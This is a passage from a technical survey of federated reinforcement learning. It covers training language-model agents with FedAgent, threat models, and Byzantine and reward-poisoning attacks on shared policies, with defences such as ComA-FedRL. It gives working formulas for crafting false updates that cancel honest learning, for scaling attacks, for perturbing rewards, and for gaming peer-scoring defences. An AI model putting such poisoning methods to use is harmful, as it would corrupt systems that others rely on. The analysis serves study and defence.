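R is the largest possible reward, and κ measures how far the agents' transition probabilities are from the mean, on a scale from 0 to 2. With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and κ = 0.1, the bound is 9, but no policy can have a value above 10, so the bound is informative only when the environments are very similar. At κ = 0.01, it is 0.9. Xie and Song also repeat a lemma that the imaginary value never exceeds the mean real value. The two houses are a counterexample, since the imaginary value is positive and both real values are zero. The bound doesn't depend on that lemma.

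Such bounds matter because finding the best shared policy exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. Xie and Song derived an error bound for a federated version of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's values and improving the policy. The bound grows with heterogeneity, but it is tighter if the agents agree on a shared value function before improving their policies, which takes an extra exchange per round.

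One remedy is for the server to choose agents whose environments are close to the average. The bound improves if the chosen agents' average distance from the whole group is less than 2γ/(1 + γ) times the average distance between any two agents. For γ = 0.9, this factor is about 0.95. In tests on a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and a traffic simulation, this selection beat the alternatives. The drawback is that an agent with an unusual environment has less influence on the policy it will have to use, and a filter against malicious updates may exclude the same agent.

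Federation can help even when agents' environments differ. Jin and colleagues used test environments that included CartPole with poles of different lengths, and they report that federation sped up local training. They also extended QAvg to deep Q-networks and to DDPG, a method for continuous actions such as how hard to push.

A personalised policy avoids this compromise by letting each agent keep part of the model to itself. In the heating example, the buildings could share what they learn about weather and staff while each learned its own starting time. Jin and colleagues found that their personalisation method improved performance in training and in new environments. *On the Linear Speedup of Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) covers agents that learn a common representation of states and combine it with their own weights. It proves that the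 number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy still falls by a factor of N, even when samples are correlated. The proof applies to temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a policy.

### Language-model agents

Chen and colleagues' method, FedAgent, combines FedAvg with GRPO for federated training of language models that act over many steps. They tested it in two simulated environments. WebShop is an online shop with 1.1 million products, where the model must find and buy what an instruction describes. ALFWorld is a household described in text, with tasks such as heating some food and putting it away.

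Chen and colleagues split the tasks among 100 clients, with 100 tasks each and some overlap. In every round, the server picked two clients at random. Each trained the shared model for three epochs, sampling 64 of its tasks per epoch, and the server averaged the two results. Training lasted 70 rounds. The comparisons were central training on all the tasks and local training on the tasks of one client, which they repeated for three different clients. Success rates, in per cent, were:

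| Model | Environment | Local (three clients) | Central | FedAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld | 29.7–45.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |
| | WebShop | 47.7–57.0 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | ALFWorld | 28.2–31.3 | 62.5 | 65.2 |
| | WebShop | 55.0–59.3 | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | ALFWorld | 35.7–42.1 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| | WebShop | 33.6–49.2 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
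| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | ALFWorld | 29.7–38.1 | 54.9 | 61.2 |
| | WebShop | 50.5–55.7 | 56.2 | 57.8 |

FedAgent beat every local run and beat central training in seven of the eight comparisons. Its advantage over local training is large on ALFWorld but only a few points in some WebShop cases. The comparison with central training seems uneven. Chen and colleagues count 210 epochs for both methods, but two clients each trained for three epochs in each of the 70 rounds, for a total of 420. By that count, FedAgent sampled twice as many tasks. The largest gap between FedAgent and central training, for the smallest model on ALFWorld, also fits poorly with their description of the training curves, in which both methods end at a success rate of about 0.5.

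They then varied the differences between clients in three ways, using the smallest model:

- Preference: some clients mostly have one type of task, such as shopping for electronics.
- Coverage: some clients have many different tasks and others only a few.
- Hardness: some clients have mostly tasks that an already trained model can solve, and others mostly tasks that it fails.

Final success rates stayed at roughly 0.5 to 0.6 even at the most extreme settings. This is good evidence that uneven tasks do little harm, but we can infer little from it about conflicts like the one between the two buildings, because a FedAgent model reads a description of its task before acting, so one policy can behave differently for different clients. All the clients also use the same shop or the same household simulator, with the same rules.

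The number of local epochs and the number of clients per round mattered more. Five local epochs per round worked better than one, even though the agents then exchanged models only 42 times instead of 210. On ALFWorld, two clients per round worked better than one or four. Noise reduction alone would favour four, so some other effect must have outweighed it.

### How much honest updates differ

A server that looks for false updates has to allow for ordinary differences between honest ones. Even in the simple two-action task, where the true gradient for θ_A is 0.25, one honest agent in 16 never draws A and reports 0, and one in 16 draws A four times and reports 0.5. With ten honest agents, at least one reports 0 or 0.5 in 74% of rounds.

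Larger batches reduce this spread. Fan and colleagues assume that the gradient from any single trajectory lies within a distance σ of the true gradient, so two honest agents can never be more than 2σ apart. If each agent averages over B trajectories, they are very probably closer than that. With probability at least 1 − δ, all honest gradients lie within this distance of one another:

2σ√(V/B), where V = 2 log(2N/δ)

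For ten agents and a probability of 99%, the distance is 0.25σ with 1,000 trajectories per agent and 0.78σ with 100. With the 16 trajectories that Fang and colleagues used for pole balancing, it is 1.95σ, hardly better than the worst case. A false gradient can then differ from the honest ones almost as much without being detected as it could if each agent had sent the gradient of a single trajectory.

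More trajectories don't help if the environments differ. In the heating example, the two controllers' first exact gradients for early, in between and late are (4.2, 1.6, −5.8) and (−5.8, 1.6, 4.2). They contain no noise, yet they point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.86. One of the simplest attacks is to send the negative of the correct gradient, and a server that sees only gradients would have trouble telling that attacker from the honest controller in the other building.

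## What the studies assume about the attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker controls, knows and wants. A result about attacks or defences holds only under its threat model. For example, a filter that catches one broken heating controller may fail against nine controllers that a single attacker has programmed to send similar false gradients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), a study of ordinary federated learning, sorts threat models by the attacker's objective, knowledge and capability. All the studies compared in this section also assume that the server is honest, because a dishonest server could change the shared policy directly and no aggregation rule would help.

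### Control, knowledge and aims

During a round, an attacker can falsify the rewards and observations an agent learns from, make the agent take actions other than those its policy chooses, or replace the update the agent sends. Tampering with rewards, observations or actions is data poisoning, since the agent still computes its update correctly, but from misleading trajectories. Replacing the update is model poisoning, which is at least as powerful because an attacker who can send any update can also send the one that false rewards would have produced.

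Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, limit the attacker to data poisoning with a budget, ε, which is the maximum distance between the false record and the true one. In their tests, ε is 1 for the whole list of rewards in a batch. Spread evenly over 100 steps, that allows a change of 0.1 per step. Their later paper, *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Etesami and Rathi, 2024), concentrates on rewards.

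Every agent receives the shared policy, so a malicious agent always knows it. The studies differ on whether the attacker also knows the other malicious agents' updates, the honest agents' updates or the aggregation rule. In *When to Intervene?* (Zheng and Chen, 2026), each malicious agent sees only the shared policy, its own trajectories and its own past updates.

The attacker usually wants to lower the policy's return. *Multi-Task Federated Reinforcement Learning with Adversaries* (Anwar and Raychowdhury, 2021) counts only the honest agents' returns, since the attacker doesn't have to use the policy it has damaged. Ma and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants the agents to learn a particular policy. For example, a gas supplier might want every boiler to start an hour early. The buildings would still be warm and the return only slightly lower, so an operator who monitors returns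 might not notice.

### Failures and attacks

False updates can also come from honest agents. Fan and colleagues cite robots with hardware faults and hospitals with errors in their records. They use the Byzantine failure model, in which a bad agent may send any vector at all. A proof that holds for every possible vector covers both a broken sensor and a deliberate attack, so the server doesn't have to work out the cause. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a detector can't distinguish failures from attacks on overall performance.

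Failures usually do less damage than attacks, because separate faults tend to cancel out. Suppose seven of ten agents in the two-action task correctly report the true gradient for θ_A, which is 0.25. If the other three are faulty and each sends +1 or −1 at random, the average has the right sign in seven rounds out of eight. If the other three are attackers who all send −1, the average is −0.125 in every round and the policy gets steadily worse. A defence that copes with random noise may therefore fail against attackers who coordinate.

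Failures can also be temporary. Fan and colleagues allow an agent to be Byzantine in some rounds and honest in others. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) divides the agents into good and bad groups for the whole run. Suppose each of ten controllers fails in 1% of rounds. Over 300 rounds, each has a 95% chance of failing at least once, so nearly all of them would belong to the bad group, even though two or more would rarely fail in the same round.

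Both papers require fewer than half of the agents to be Byzantine. As *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains, a malicious majority can define what the server treats as normal behaviour. If five agents send 0.25 and five send −0.25, a server with only these numbers cannot determine which five are honest.

The server may also need an estimate of how many agents are malicious. Fan and colleagues write that their server has no information about whether any agents are Byzantine. But their filter checks whether it has kept at least N − f agents, so the operator has to supply a value for f.

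### The assumptions side by side

| Study | Malicious agents | What they control | What they know | What the server does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and Raychowdhury | 1 of 12 (mazes), 1 of 4 (drones) | The parameters they send | Their own last parameters, the server's reply and its averaging weights | Averages |
| Fan and colleagues | 3 of 10 in tests, any f below N/2 in the proof | The gradient they send | No limit in the proof; in one test they know the filter and collude | Filters gradients and collects its own trajectories |
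| Ma and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | 1 of 3 or 1 of 4 in the 2023 tests | Their local environment only | Their own data and model, and the shared policy | Averages |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Any f below N/2 | The update they send | Possibly a great deal; they may collaborate | Applies a robust aggregation rule |
| Fang and colleagues | 9 of 30 | Their trajectories or the update they send | The aggregation rule, plus either all updates or only the malicious agents' | Averages or applies one of five robust rules |
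| Zheng and Chen | 10 of 30 | The update they send | Their own data and past updates, and the shared policy | Averages or applies one of three robust rules |

The studies also differ in whether they assume that honest agents have identical environments. Anwar and Raychowdhury put each agent in a different maze or building. Fan et al., Ma et al. and Ganesh et al. assume identical environments, which makes a false update easier to recognise.

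The number of malicious agents can matter less than how they are spread across groups. In some of Zheng and Chen's tests, the server splits the 30 agents into five groups of six, and each group contains exactly two attackers. A random split would spread the attackers this evenly only 2.5% of the time. Otherwise, at least one group would have three or more attackers, which is at least half its members.

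Assuming a powerful attacker makes a defence study more convincing and an attack study less convincing. A proof that covers nine attackers with full knowledge also covers three with less, since the nine could choose to behave like the three. But an attack that works with nine fully informed agents may fail with three that see only their own data.

### Tampering with an agent's own sensors

Ma and colleagues say that their kind of attack "can be easily implemented in real-world scenarios". The attacker buys a device that belongs to the federation and feeds false signals to its sensors. Fang and colleagues consider attacks that manipulate environments or rewards often impractical and leave them out. The distinction is narrow, because their threat model lets malicious agents corrupt their training trajectories, for instance by acting at random.

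The attack that Ma and colleagues test calculates how each reward affects the training objective, then changes the rewards accordingly after the agent has collected its batch. Anyone can make a controller learn from the wrong temperatures by putting a lamp next to its thermostat, but changes this precise would require access to the software that handles the rewards. On most devices, that access would probably let the attacker change the update as well, leaving it little reason to limit itself to false rewards.

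Data poisoning remains a separate threat when the attacker can alter the data but not the training program, as when a device computes its updates in protected hardware but takes its readings from ordinary sensors. The attacker would then need another way to obtain the shared policy, or could make only cruder changes to the data.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two threat models practical in deployed federated learning. In one, the attacker corrupts stored data before training and never sees the model. In the other, it controls devices during training, sees the model and sends false updates. Reward poisoning fits neither well. A reinforcement learning agent collects new experience in every round, so the attacker has to keep tampering throughout training.

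### What a malicious agent can find out

The most demanding assumption is full knowledge, where the attacker sees every honest update before sending its own. Agents normally have no access to one another's updates, so the attacker would have to intercept their messages or break into the server. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that the attacker also can't finish its false update until the slowest honest participant has sent its own, and by then the deadline for the round may have passed.

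Partial knowledge can be nearly as useful as full knowledge, though, if all the environments are the same. The nine malicious agents in Fang and colleagues' study can each compute an honest gradient first and compare them. In the two-action task with four draws per agent, the average of nine honest gradients has a standard deviation of 0.042 around the true gradient, compared with 0.027 for the average of the other 21 agents' gradients. Seeing those 21 gradients would therefore improve the attacker's estimate only a little. If the environments differ, the malicious agents' own data predict less accurately what the honest agents will send.

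Even a single attacker can learn something about the other agents' updates if the server uses a plain average. Suppose ten agents' updates average 0.25 and the attacker sent 0.07. The other nine then averaged 0.27. Anwar and Raychowdhury's attacker reasons this way to estimate what the honest agents will send next. They say it relies on its own last message and the server's reply, but their formula also contains the server's averaging weights, so the attacker must know or guess those too.

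Zheng and Chen assume the least knowledge, since their attackers know neither the aggregation rule nor anyone else's updates. But the attackers seem to need some coordination beforehand. Each one pushes the policy towards a particular action, which Zheng and Chen assign before training starts. On pole balancing, where there are only two actions, all ten attackers get the same one, because attackers pushing in opposite directions could cancel each other out. In *XFED* (2026), which studies attacks against federated classifiers, the malicious participants don't communicate with one another at all.

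### A server with its own environment

In Fan and colleagues' method, the server has its own copy of the environment. Each round, it takes several extra training steps using small batches of trajectories from that copy. These batches total, on average, as many trajectories as one agent collects that round.

Ganesh and colleagues object that this is "not generally allowed under federated learning" because it could leak data and endanger privacy. In their method, the agents do all the sampling and the server only combines what they send.

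Whether the privacy objection applies depends on where the server's environment comes from. A simulator based on the laws of physics reveals nothing about any agent's trajectories, but one built from patients' records might. A practical objection seems stronger. An operator with an accurate simulator could train a policy in it without any agents. The agents would still save the operator computing time, but it would no longer need their experience, and that need is the main reason to federate.

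The server makes little use of its own trajectories to catch attackers. Fan and colleagues' filter compares the agents' gradients only with one another, and the server uses its own samples afterwards to reduce noise. The server can also use them to estimate σ, the bound on noise in honest agents' gradients that sets the filter's threshold. The filter could therefore work without a simulator if the operator had another way to choose σ, but the proof covers the complete algorithm, including the server's sampling. This algorithm is among the defences tested by Fang and colleagues and by Zheng and Chen, so some of their experiments also assume that the server can sample its own trajectories.

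### How realistic a 30% share is

In most of these studies' experiments, between a quarter and a third of the agents are malicious. The debate about whether such shares are realistic comes from ordinary federated learning, where deployed systems exist. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the example of Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations. An attacker with 25% of the participants would control 250 million phones. They consider shares of 0.01% to 0.1% practical and even 1% too high.

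They conclude that even the plain average is highly robust when the share of malicious participants is practical, but this seems inconsistent with some of their own results. On a dataset of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of participants lowered accuracy only from 83.4% to 81.4%, but model poisoning by 0.01% lowered it to 73.4%, a large loss from one participant in 10,000. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with robust rules, attacks by 1% of participants lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings.

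The percentage of malicious members is a poor guide to how hard an attack would be in a small federation. In a group of ten hospitals, one malicious member is already 10%, and 30% is only three hospitals, compared with 300 million devices in a federation of a billion phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues still think model poisoning is unlikely in such groups, because the members have signed contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software. That is a good reason to doubt that several hospitals would commit fraud at once, but a weaker reason to doubt that an attacker could break into a supplier whose software three of them use.

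Large shares may also be cheap if anyone can join. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) distinguishes between taking over existing participants and registering fake ones. Its cost estimates work out to $100 per participant taken over and $1 per fake. In a federation with 3,400 honest participants, an attacker could reach a 30% share by registering 1,458 fakes for $1,458. Taking over 170 existing participants, or 5%, would cost $17,000. A fake heating controller doesn't need a building, since it only has to send numbers that look like a gradient. How realistic a 30% share is therefore depends heavily on how carefully the operator checks who joins.

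Chen, Zhao and colleagues argue that random selection of participants makes attacks on large federations much harder than the usual experiments suggest. If the server picks 10% of participants per round, a given malicious participant has a one in 100,000 chance of taking part in five particular rounds in a row. They also calculate that if the server picks ten participants out of 100, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. The exact figure is 69, because the server can't pick the same participant twice.

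But an attacker doesn't need that much certainty. If 30 of the 100 agents are malicious, a round of ten includes three of them on average, and five or more in about 14% of rounds, or about 40 rounds in a run of 300. In those rounds the honest agents have no majority, so the guarantees for f below N/2 no longer apply. Random selection makes a persistent attack by a few agents harder but occasionally gives a large minority control of a round. Fan and colleagues, like Zheng and Chen, avoid this problem by having every agent report in every round.

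These arguments about majorities all assume a robust aggregation rule. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list 14 platforms for federated learning, and only three offer one. With a plain average, a single attacker can outweigh any number of honest agents by sending a large enough value. If nine honest agents report a gradient of 0.25, the tenth can turn the average into −0.25 by sending −4.75.

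## False parameters sent to a server that averages

Suppose a fourth agent joins the three honest ones in the two-action task. The honest agents' gradients for θ_A were 0.375, 0.125 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75. The fourth agent gathers no experience and sends −0.75 for θ_A and 0.75 for θ_B. The mean of the four gradients is 0, so the policy stays at 50/50 despite the honest agents' twelve draws.

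### Why no choice of weights helps

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against any server that adds up messages with fixed weights. Let the server compute w₁V₁ + … + w_N V_N, where Vᵢ is agent i's message and none of the weights is zero. Agent N can make the result equal any vector U by sending

V_N = (U − w₁V₁ − … − w_{N−1}V_{N−1}) / w_N

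When the server multiplies the attacker's submission by w_N and adds the rest, the other agents' contributions cancel and only U remains. If U = 0, the agents learn nothing from that round. The server could prevent this by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but only if it knew which agent was the attacker.

Unequal weights can help the attacker. FedAvg weights each agent by the amount of data it reports. If the fourth agent claims as much data as the other three together, it gets a weight of one half and can cancel their gradients by sending −0.25, which is no larger in magnitude than an honest gradient. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (2026) presents a design for small power grids that train part of a policy together. Its server does not use FedAvg because FedAvg is "provably unsafe under even a single adversarial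 client".

The proof assumes that the attacker can send a message of any size and knows what everyone else has sent. Anwar and Raychowdhury studied how much damage one agent can do without seeing the other agents' messages, and how large its own messages have to be.

### Mazes, drones and a smoothing average

In their system, each agent trains in its own environment and sends its whole set of policy parameters after every episode. The server gives each agent a slightly different reply:

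θᵢ⁺ = αθᵢ⁻ + β Σⱼ≠ᵢ θⱼ⁻, where β = (1 − α)/(N − 1)

Here θᵢ⁻ is what agent i sends and θᵢ⁺ is what it gets back. The weight α controls how much of its own policy an agent keeps. During training, α and β both approach 1/N, so the replies become a plain average and all the agents end up with the same policy.

*A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that, for policies stored as tables, training with this method reaches a point where the gradient of the shared objective is zero. Its argument that training reaches the best possible policy requires further conditions on how the environments overlap. Anwar and Raychowdhury cite this proof when they write that the method provably reaches a jointly optimal policy if everyone is honest, which is a stronger claim than the proof supports. The damage figures below therefore compare attacked runs with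 honest runs that may not be optimal.

The simpler test uses twelve mazes of 10 × 10 cells, with one agent in each. An agent has to reach a goal without entering a deadly cell, and it observes only the four cells next to it. Each of those is deadly, free or the goal, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible states. The agent chooses from four moves, so the policy is a table of 81 × 4 = 324 parameters. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for entering a deadly cell, 0.1 for a step towards the goal and −0.1 for a step away from it.

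In the harder test, four drones fly through four simulated buildings. Each has a front camera and 25 possible actions, and a neural network chooses among them. The drones try to fly as far as they can before crashing, with no set destination. In both tests, one agent is the attacker, and only the other agents' results count.

### Random parameters and the opposite goal

Each attack produces a vector of false parameters with about the same norm as an average honest one. The attacker multiplies this vector by a scaling factor λ before sending it, so λ = 1 gives a message of normal magnitude. Nearly any nonzero vector ruins the policy if λ is large enough, but a server could easily notice such a message. Anwar and Raychowdhury therefore rate an attack more highly if it does the same damage with a smaller λ.

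The crudest attack is to send random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. This takes no knowledge of the task.

In the opposite-goal attack, the attacker trains a policy in its own environment to get the lowest possible return, then sends that policy's parameters. This may be more dangerous than sending random numbers if the environments are nearly identical. But the attacker learns only about the states in its own maze. If its maze has no cell with deadly squares above and to the left, it never learns the worst move there, so its table has no learned values to counter what the honest agents learned about such cells. Even in shared states, the attacker's parameters may not be the reverse of the honest ones, because the mazes differ and training can settle on different policies.

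An attacker also has to send larger false parameters to teach bad behaviour than to erase good behaviour. When all the parameters of a softmax policy are equal, it chooses every action with the same probability, and a drone that steers at random soon hits a wall. To get this result, an attacker only has to bring the average back to zero, but to make the agents prefer bad actions, it has to push the average past zero. In the two-action example, the attacker sent −0.75 to erase what the agents had learned in the round, and would have to send −1.75 to reverse it, which would make the mean −0.25.

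### Cancelling what the others learned

Anwar and Raychowdhury named their third attack AdAMInG, for adversarial attack by minimizing information gain. The attacker estimates the average of the honest agents' parameters and sends its negative. Their equation for the false parameters has inconsistent signs, but the attack can be derived directly from the averaging rule.

In the last round, the attacker (agent l) sent θₗ⁻ and received θₗ⁺. If m is the mean of the honest agents' parameters, the reply was

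θₗ⁺ = αθₗ⁻ + β(N − 1)m

The attacker knows everything in this equation except m, so it can solve for it:

m = (θₗ⁺ − αθₗ⁻) / ((N − 1)β)

It then sends −λm. The estimate is one round old, but with a small learning rate the honest parameters have hardly changed since. Once α and β have both reached 1/N, the server's new average is approximately

((N − 1)m − λm)/N = m(N − 1 − λ)/N

At λ = N − 1, nothing of m is left. With twelve agents and λ = 1, five sixths of m remains. This loss is more serious than it looks because m contains everything the agents have learned since training began, so each round removes a sixth of both the old learning and the new.

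Suppose, as a simplification, that each round of honest training adds one step of fixed length in a fixed direction. The policy stops improving once the attack removes as much per round as the honest agents add. That happens when it holds this many steps' worth of learning:

(N − 1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

With twelve agents and λ = 1, training for 1,000 rounds gets the agents no further than five steps from where they started.

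The attacker's message has a normal size only when the server measures the whole set of parameters. At the five-step ceiling, each honest agent receives five steps' worth of parameters and returns six. The attacker receives five and returns minus six, a change of eleven steps in the wrong direction. If the server compared each message with the policy it had just sent out, it would find one change eleven times as long as the others. If the agents sent gradients instead, and the attacker's gradient were as long as the others, it could cancel only one honest agent's gradient per round. Training would continue, but about a sixth slower than in a federation of twelve honest agents.

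Zheng and Chen limit the false updates in this stricter sense by having attackers rescale each one to the length of the honest update they would otherwise have sent. When ten of 30 agents attacked a plain average this way, the damage varied widely by task. The final return fell by 351 points on Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, and by 1.6 on CartPole. On LunarLander, the attacked policy scored 57 points higher than the honest one. Each figure is an average over only three runs, so the improvement may be chance. Limiting the length of updates evidently doesn't make averaging safe, but it means attackers can't be sure of succeeding.

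### What the attacks did in the mazes

Anwar and Raychowdhury report a "probability of successful attack", which is really the proportional drop in the honest agents' success rate. If the honest agents reach the goal in 90% of attempts without an attacker and 45% with one, the figure is 50%.

With λ = 11, the number of honest agents, all three attacks scored above 96%. With λ = 1, AdAMInG still scored 98%, while the random and opposite-goal attacks were only about half as effective. At this setting, with a learning rate of 0.2, the opposite-goal attack did slightly better than the random attack. At higher learning rates it did worse, which Anwar and Raychowdhury attribute to the states missing from the attacker's maze.

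All three attacks got weaker as the learning rate rose. For AdAMInG, the ceiling explains this, because five long steps take the policy further than five short ones. Real gradients also tend to be large at first and shrink as the policy improves, so the honest agents make progress until their steps are just large enough to balance the attack. An operator can't rely on raising the learning rate as a defence, though, because a rate that is too high also spoils honest training.

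More honest agents also weaken the attack, unless the attacker sends larger messages to compensate. Anwar and Raychowdhury derived the scale λ₂ that an attacker needs among N₂ agents to match an attack of scale λ₁ among N₁:

λ₂ = N₂(1 + λ₁)/N₁ − 1

An attacker among eight agents with λ = 1 should do as well as one among twelve with λ = 2, because the ceiling is three steps in both cases. The measured scores were 99.75% and 99.49%, respectively. By the same formula, an attacker among 100 agents would need λ = 24 to produce that ceiling. With λ = 1, the ceiling would be 49 steps, so a single attacker that sends messages of normal size is mainly a threat to small federations.

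### What the attacks did to the drones

Without an attacker, the three honest drones flew an average of 1,137 metres before crashing. Under AdAMInG, they averaged 6 metres. The other attacks had little effect, and the drones averaged 1,098 metres under the random-parameter attack and 1,076 metres under the opposite-goal attack.

The step-counting argument doesn't explain that gap. By the same arithmetic, an attacker that sends only zeros limits four agents to three steps' worth of learning, so random numbers with a mean of zero should have done serious harm too. The gap may exist because neural networks cope better with added noise than with shrinking. With four agents and λ = 1, AdAMInG halves the average in every round. Halving every weight in a five-layer network can shrink its output to as little as 1/32 of its original size, because each layer halves the signal again.

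*FRL-FI* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2022) tested accidental errors in similar maze and drone tasks by flipping random bits in the parameters and other stored values. When the faults were in an agent, the server's averaging smoothed them out and the other agents helped the faulty one recover. Faults in the server did more harm because they reached every agent. Even when errors came late in maze training, at episode 900, the shared policy returned to a success rate above 96% with enough further training. Further training doesn't help against AdAMInG because the attack pushes against the honest average in every round, while a random fault happens once and in no particular direction.

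### ComA-FedRL: agents test one another's policies

The same paper proposes a defence called Communication Adaptive Federated RL (ComA-FedRL), in which agents whose policies do badly in other agents' environments report to the server less often. No agent is expelled, because the server can't identify the malicious ones with certainty.

Training starts with a phase in which every agent learns alone. Every eight episodes, the agents send their policies to the server, which hands them out again at random. Each agent runs the policy it receives and reports the total reward. At the end of the phase, the server averages each policy's scores and compares the result with a threshold. Agents above it report frequently from then on, and agents below it report rarely. The server repeats the tests during training and doubles the reporting interval of any agent that fails again.

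The ceiling shows why rare reporting works. If an AdAMInG attacker among twelve agents reports in one round out of ten, and the server leaves it out of the other nine, the honest agents can add ten steps between attacks. Just after each attack, the policy then holds about 50 steps' worth of learning instead of five.

In the mazes, ComA-FedRL brought the success of the attacks down to below 10%. The mean flight distances for the drones, in metres, were:

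| Attack | Smoothing average | ComA-FedRL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,137 | 1,156 |
| Random parameters | 1,098 | 1,134 |
| Opposite goal | 1,076 | 1,028 |
| AdAMInG | 6 | 1,042 |

The recovery from 6 metres to 1,042 is impressive, and the defence did not shorten flights when there was no attacker. But under the opposite-goal attack, the drones flew slightly further without the defence. Anwar and Raychowdhury report a success rate below 10% for every attack on the defended drones. For the opposite-goal attack, this is true only if the baseline is the 1,137 metres that undefended drones flew with no attacker. Compared with the 1,156 metres that drones using ComA-FedRL flew with no attacker, the loss is 11%.

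### What the tests cost

A drone that crashes while running a stranger's policy does no damage in a simulator, but a real drone would break. A building would have to let an unknown and possibly malicious controller run its boiler, and no hospital could test another hospital's treatment policy on its patients just to score it.

The tests also delay cooperation. The agents trained alone, without learning from one another's experience, for 600 of the 1,000 maze episodes and 1,000 of the 4,000 drone episodes.

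An honest agent in an unusual environment may fail the tests. In the earlier heating example, starting the boiler early earned 10 in the stone building and −20 in the light one. If nine light buildings and one stone building tested one another's policies, the stone building's controller would score −20 in every light building and look like an attacker. Similarly, in the maze experiments, the server at first flagged an honest agent as a probable attacker and corrected the mistake later. Correction can be slow because the server in the published algorithm runs new tests only in rounds when every agent reports. An agent that reports every 64 rounds must therefore wait at least 64 rounds to be tested again.

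An attacker can also lie about how well the policies it tests perform. In Anwar and Raychowdhury's experiments, the attacker reports −1 for every policy, since it can't tell whose policy it has. But the server takes a plain average of the scores, so, as with a plain average of gradients, a single evaluator could ruin any policy's average by reporting −1,000, unless the server limits the range of scores.

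A patient attacker could also build up a good record first, because the algorithm as written averages all of an agent's past scores. The solo phase in the mazes has room for 75 tests. If the threshold is zero and the attacker sends good policies that score 0.5 in each of those tests, it can then send policies that score −0.5 for another 75 tests before its average falls to the threshold.

Ma and colleagues describe an alternative in which the server tests the policies itself, so participants can't report false scores. The server needs its own environment for this, with the problems that brings. It then weights each policy by its average reward divided by the sum of all the average rewards, which works only if rewards are positive. If two heating policies average −1 and −3, their weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the worse policy counts three times as much as the better one.

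Anwar and Raychowdhury ran all their experiments with a single attacker and call the extension of the attacks to several "straight forward". That seems right for the attacks, since several agents can cancel the honest average together, each sending a smaller message. The defence is harder to extend, because attackers who know one another's policies can give those policies good scores. Suppose honest policies score 0.5 in honest environments and malicious ones score −0.5. If one of ten agents is an attacker and reports −1 for everyone else, honest policies average 0.33 and the attacker's averages −0.5. If three are attackers, and they report −1 for honest agents and +1 for one another, honest policies average 0 and malicious ones −0.17, so the server has very little room to set a threshold between them.

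## Falsified rewards and observations inside an agent's own environment

An agent with false rewards or observations can follow the protocol exactly and still return a harmful update. Suppose a fourth agent joins the two-action task and draws AABB, but someone has swapped its rewards, so that A earns a reward of 0 and B earns a reward of 1. Each A adds nothing to the gradient for θ_A. Each B adds −0.5, because making B more likely makes A less likely. The agent therefore reports 2 × (−0.5)/4 = −0.25, where the true rewards would have given +0.25.

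The three honest agents' gradients add up to 0.75, so the mean of all four is 0.125. The policy still improves, but at half the speed, whereas the forged gradient of −0.75 in the previous section stopped it. False rewards can also stop it if nothing limits their size, since a reward of 3 for each B gives a gradient of −0.75.

A false observation makes the agent attribute a real outcome to the wrong state. If a thermostat reads 15 degrees in an office that is at 21, the controller can leave the boiler off without anyone getting cold, so it learns to leave the boiler off at 15 degrees. The server then spreads some of this error to every other building. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (Sun, Huo and Huang, 2020) gives examples from a product recommendation system. Blocking a user's click falsifies the reward, raising a teenager's recorded age falsifies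 the state, and inserting a fake recommendation changes the action. Fang and colleagues test only one kind of data poisoning, in which the agent acts at random.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Ma and colleagues describe the attacker's task as choosing false rewards for every local step of every round so as to minimise a loss, which depends on the server's final policy. For general damage, the loss is the policy's expected return. For a targeted attack, it is the distance between the final policy and the one the attacker wants. The choice has to respect five constraints:

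- Every agent starts each round from the server's policy.
- Honest agents train on their true trajectories.
- The compromised agent uses the same training algorithm, but on a record with false rewards.
- The server combines the resulting policies by its usual rule.
- In each local step, the distance between the false and the true list of rewards is at most ε.

The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Swapping the rewards of AABB changes four rewards by 1 each, which gives a distance of 2. The attacker gets the full budget again at every local step. Sun and colleagues' version for a single learner also limits how many training iterations the attacker may poison, but Ma and colleagues' attacker may poison all of them. Although their 2023 formulation also allows false states and actions, the experiments in both papers change only rewards.

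An attacker can't solve this problem exactly, because the best false rewards now depend on trajectories that the agents haven't produced yet. Shortsighted tampering can even help the learner. In the earlier boiler example, firing at six o'clock gives an immediate reward of −2, while leaving the boiler off gives 0. An attacker who looked only at the immediate reward would encourage firing, which is the better policy.

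Ma and colleagues therefore poison one batch at a time:

r̂ = r − ε ∇ᵣJ / ‖∇ᵣJ‖

Here r is the true list of rewards, r̂ is the false one, and J is the objective that the agent computes from its record. The gradient ∇ᵣJ measures how strongly J depends on each reward, so the formula uses the whole budget to change the rewards in the direction that lowers J fastest. The agent then trains on the false rewards.

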